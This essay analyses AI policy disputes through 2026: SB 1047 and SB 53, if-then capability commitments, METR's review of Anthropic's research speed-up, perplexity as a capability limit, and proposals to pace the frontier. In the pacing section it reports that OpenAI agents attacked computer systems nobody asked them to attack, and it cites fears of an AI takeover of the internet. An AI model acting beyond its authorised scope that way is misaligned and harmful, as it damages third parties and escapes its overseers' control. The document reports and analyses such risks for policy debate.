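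By then it could be too late for a pause. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether he was assuming that a clear warning would come in time if he was wrong about society's ability to defend itself, and he said he was. People who expect such a warning can reasonably support transparency and wait, while those who don't will see transparency as useful mainly if governments are ready to act on what they learn.

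The joint statement leaves this question open. Its signatories said they were still working on measures that could distinguish their two futures. A commenter asked them what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The signatories want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but they haven't agreed on what a government should do if it finds one.

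## Can rules depend on evidence of capability instead of a forecast?

Rules can depend on evidence of capability, so some people can support the same rule even though their forecasts differ. But they still have to agree on how to measure the capability, who decides whether a system has it, and whether the evidence will come in time. Judging the timing often requires a forecast. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, and signed a milder one a year later.

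### The arguments over SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August 2024, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

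These duties applied to every model above the threshold, whether or not anyone had evidence that it was dangerous. The threshold was therefore a proxy for a forecast that models this large might soon be able to do serious damage. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, also let models qualify based on what they could reasonably be expected to do. The legislature replaced that with the simpler test of size and cost.

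Prominent computer scientists and technology companies were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter in favour of it, as did the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

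Some of the argument was about forecasts. Hinton and Bengio thought AI could become dangerous within years. LeCun had written that spring that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. If he had come to share their forecast, he would have lost one of his reasons for opposing the bill.

His other reasons concerned liability, where forecasts matter less. The law firm Pillsbury described SB 1047 as one of the first significant US bills to make developers of AI models liable, and said it covered large models regardless of their potential for harm. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. Supporters could answer that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The bill went further by letting the state sue over an imminent threat to public safety,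 before anyone was hurt. Whether a developer should pay when a customer misuses a model depends mostly on fairness and incentives, although a forecast can affect which misuses the developer should have foreseen.

The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and modify, involved predictions about companies and courts as well as about AI. Li and LeCun feared that companies would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. The bill's final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but it still required them to consider how other people might modify a model. Someone who expected open models to stay harmless should have expected the bill to block very few releases, unless they thought courts would misjudge the risk.

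People also disagreed about what the bill required. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to adopt, publish and follow a safety policy. Reading the bill can settle much of that disagreement, but not what a court would have counted as an "unreasonable" risk.

### The veto and a milder law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that size and cost are poor guides to danger, that smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

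These objections would lead to different laws. If small models may be just as dangerous, SB 1047 covered too few models. If the setting matters most, a hospital's use of AI needs rules more than the model does, but such rules would do little to stop a criminal from planning an attack at home with a general chatbot. Newsom's request for empirical analysis is the closest of the three to a call for rules based on evidence of capability.

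He asked Li and other experts for advice, and their report came out in June 2025. Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. They argued that evidence includes more than past harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They recommended disclosure, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, without trying to agree on a forecast.

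Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of this advice, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
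| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for regulating by computing power, yet the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold's crudeness matters less when developers who cross it must publish documents than when they could be barred from releasing a model. The penalties also differ greatly. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, on top of any damages.

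SB 53 therefore avoided the forecast dispute mainly by making a wrong forecast much less harmful. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous loses little by supporting a disclosure rule, as the 2025 joint statement by rival forecasters also suggests. Some opponents think even disclosure is too great a burden for small firms. The revenue threshold is meant to protect these firms, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them that burden.

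SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the capability thresholds it uses and explain what it will do when a model reaches them, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the response. If a company reported that a model could help people make a biological weapon and released it with weak safeguards, the law would give the state no general power to stop the release. Legislators would then repeat the debate of 2024, although with better information.

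### How an if-then rule works

An if-then rule takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or other condition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, argued for such rules in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He now works at Anthropic on the company's version, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

A rule of this kind has to specify a capability, a test for it and a required response. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is giving interactive advice that would let a malicious person build and release a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a chance of success above 10% would count. A developer may release a model with this capability only if determined users reliably fail to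 get such advice from it, and must store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions must stop until it can.

Karnofsky thought rules that depend on evidence of capability could appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Those who think the capability will come soon would expect strong protection soon, and those who think it will come much later or never would expect to pay for little more than tests.

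The break-even example shows how this works. There, the licence costs 1 unit and saves 10 on average if the capability arrives. Suppose regular tests cost 0.05, and developers need a licence only after a test finds the capability. If *d* is the chance that a test finds it in time, the expected net benefit is

*p* × *d* × (10 − 1) − 0.05.

| Expected net benefit | Lawyer (*p* = 0.05) | Engineer (*p* = 0.6) |
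|---|---|---|
| Licence for everyone now | −0.5 | 5 |
| If-then rule, test never misses | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| If-then rule, test catches half of cases in time | 0.18 | 2.65 |

The lawyer and the engineer both prefer the if-then rule to an immediate licence when the test is perfect, but the engineer prefers the licence when the test is unreliable, while the lawyer still supports the rule. The engineer switches when *d* falls below about 94%, so modest doubt about the tests is enough to make them disagree again.

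An if-then rule also can't resolve a disagreement about consequences or about the policy's effect. A lawyer who thinks the licence would hardly reduce the danger will oppose it regardless of the test results.

### Tests that come too late or mean too little

The ideal test of Karnofsky's example would give novices an AI model and ask them to build a real weapon, but nobody could run that test safely. Researchers can instead set similar laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. Most developers started with simple question-and-answer tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be, so these tests become less useful as AI improves and more models pass. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, because better prompts or extra tools can reveal abilities that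 a first attempt missed.

After AI matched a team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, forecasters' median estimate of biological risk was no higher than an earlier panel's had been. A government that had made that test its trigger would also have faced immediate pressure to replace it. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as behaving deceptively, and that developers should respond as if they had promised to. Its warning about moving thresholds is reasonable, but it is easy to invent a 2020 threshold after seeing what AI did next, and some real ones from that year might have been badly chosen.

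To allow for slow tests, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near. This is sensible if safeguards take a long time to build. But people who expect faster progress will want a larger buffer, so the choice of buffer still depends on forecasts.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered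 a speed-up above twofold plausible.

METR then sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's separate assessment, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

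| How METR measured the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |

It also matters whether the threshold covers the total speed-up or only the part that AI causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone makes work roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. A rule triggered by a doubling of the total pace would then apply, but one that counted only AI's contribution would not. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that regulators would have to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

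On 10 November, in an amended filing for investors, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. There is a good argument for allowing that. If AI is speeding up its own development, a company that waits for a clear measurement may find that the next model is already much more capable. But anyone who had accepted the threshold to avoid arguing about forecasts would now have to argue about Anthropic's forecast.

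They would also have little public evidence to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing it could worsen the race the threshold is meant to control. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic.

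METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and had badly framed questions. METR had better evidence by November because it had access to benchmark data, interviews and figures on computing. Even so, METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it. A law with a similar threshold would need an evaluator with at least this much access, and a rule for what happens when the evidence supports both 1.4 and 1.9.

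### Should perplexity be the yardstick?

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This is an if-then rule for the whole industry, so it needs a measure of general capability. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

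If a model gives the actual next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probabilities multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate and usually falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a company can often estimate it before training. Results on a pass-or-fail test of a dangerous skill are much harder to estimate in advance.

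Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable while the official number hardly changed.

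Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was similar, since computing power is also a stand-in for what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle this dispute without agreeing on when any capability will arrive. They could score many companies' past models on perplexity and on tests of dangerous skills, and see how well perplexity predicts the test results. Using several measures and keeping some of the test material secret would be better than relying on a single number that everybody can train for. Each company may also prefer a measure on which its rivals reach the limit first, which is a good reason for someone else to choose it.

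### A panel to decide when AGI has arrived

OpenAI and Microsoft once tied large payments to a capability trigger. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until it achieved AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

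The panel dealt with a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, but it did not supply a test for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The experts would have had to decide whether "most" meant 51% or 90%, whether the work included physical jobs such as plumbing, and whether a system counts if it is better than people but costs more. A panel can give binding answers, but different panels might disagree.

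The companies amended the agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. That removed the main reason for a panel. Even with excellent lawyers and a strong incentive to define the trigger well, the companies ended up preferring a date. A date works for dividing revenue because each side can adjust the price to reflect its own forecast. It works much less well for safety because a dangerous capability may arrive before the date or long after it.

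### The 2026 argument over pacing

The autumn 2026 argument over slowing AI development combined forecasts, financial interests and principles. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

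In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, Amodei thought that current models offered plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei had accepted for years that AI could be dangerous, but changed position on policy after models became more capable.

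Amodei followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

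Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This reason combines a principle about who should hold power with a forecast of how quickly China could catch up, and people could accept either without the other.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

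A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did for a few weeks, but it may lose customers to rivals that don't. An agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. This answers part of Sacks's question, but not the charge that the resulting rules would favour large companies, which can more easily pay for audits and resident evaluators.

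That charge is partly a prediction, and a legislator could check it against the text of a bill by asking whether the bill covers only companies that can train the most powerful models, and whether a new company could reach that level and still afford to comply. The charge is weak if the rules mainly burden today's leaders, but if they make it much harder for anyone to challenge those leaders, it is strong even if Amodei's forecast is right.

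A delay slows Anthropic down, but rules that slowed everyone could protect its lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the plan. Investors may have expected the rules to help the company, or they may just have been reassured that the delay was short. Either way, the rise isn't evidence about whether AI is about to become dangerous.

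Critics who share Sacks's suspicion can want the opposite policy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. This objection is mainly about who should hold power, so better evidence about AI progress would not change it, though giving outsiders authority to set the pace might resolve it.

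The AI Futures Project shares much of Amodei's forecast and thinks the plan does too little. Lifland and colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. This is probably due in part to the smaller-scale research that Anthropic continues during the delay. Its competitors also carry on as before.

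The proposed waiting period would do more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months per model.

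These claims about policy effects depend on a model in which AI is already accelerating AI research. Someone who expects slower progress would get different numbers, but would also see less need for the wait. Amodei cannot dismiss them as easily, because his goal was an extra year or two and the forecasts behind the estimates are similar to his own. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop, objects more strongly. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the plan to driving through thick fog near a cliff and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

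| Claim in the dispute | Kind of claim | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI agents could take over the internet within a year | Capability forecast | Tests of agents in closed networks |
| A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months | Policy effect | Records of how much each new model speeds up research |
| The rules would protect today's leading companies | Policy effect, often with an accusation about motives | The text of the bill and the costs for a new company |
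| AI companies should not set the pace themselves | Principle | Putting someone else in charge |
| Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Principle and forecast | For the forecast, evidence of how far behind they are |

People on different sides of this dispute already agree on some measures. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September, supports steps similar to resident evaluators. The speed limit is more contentious, and tying it to evidence might reduce the disagreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time. A law could start with a short wait and lengthen it as the measured speed-up increased, which would impose little burden if Amodei's forecast was wrong. To apply such a law to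 Anthropic today, legislators would first have to decide whether the speed-up was 1.4 or 1.9.
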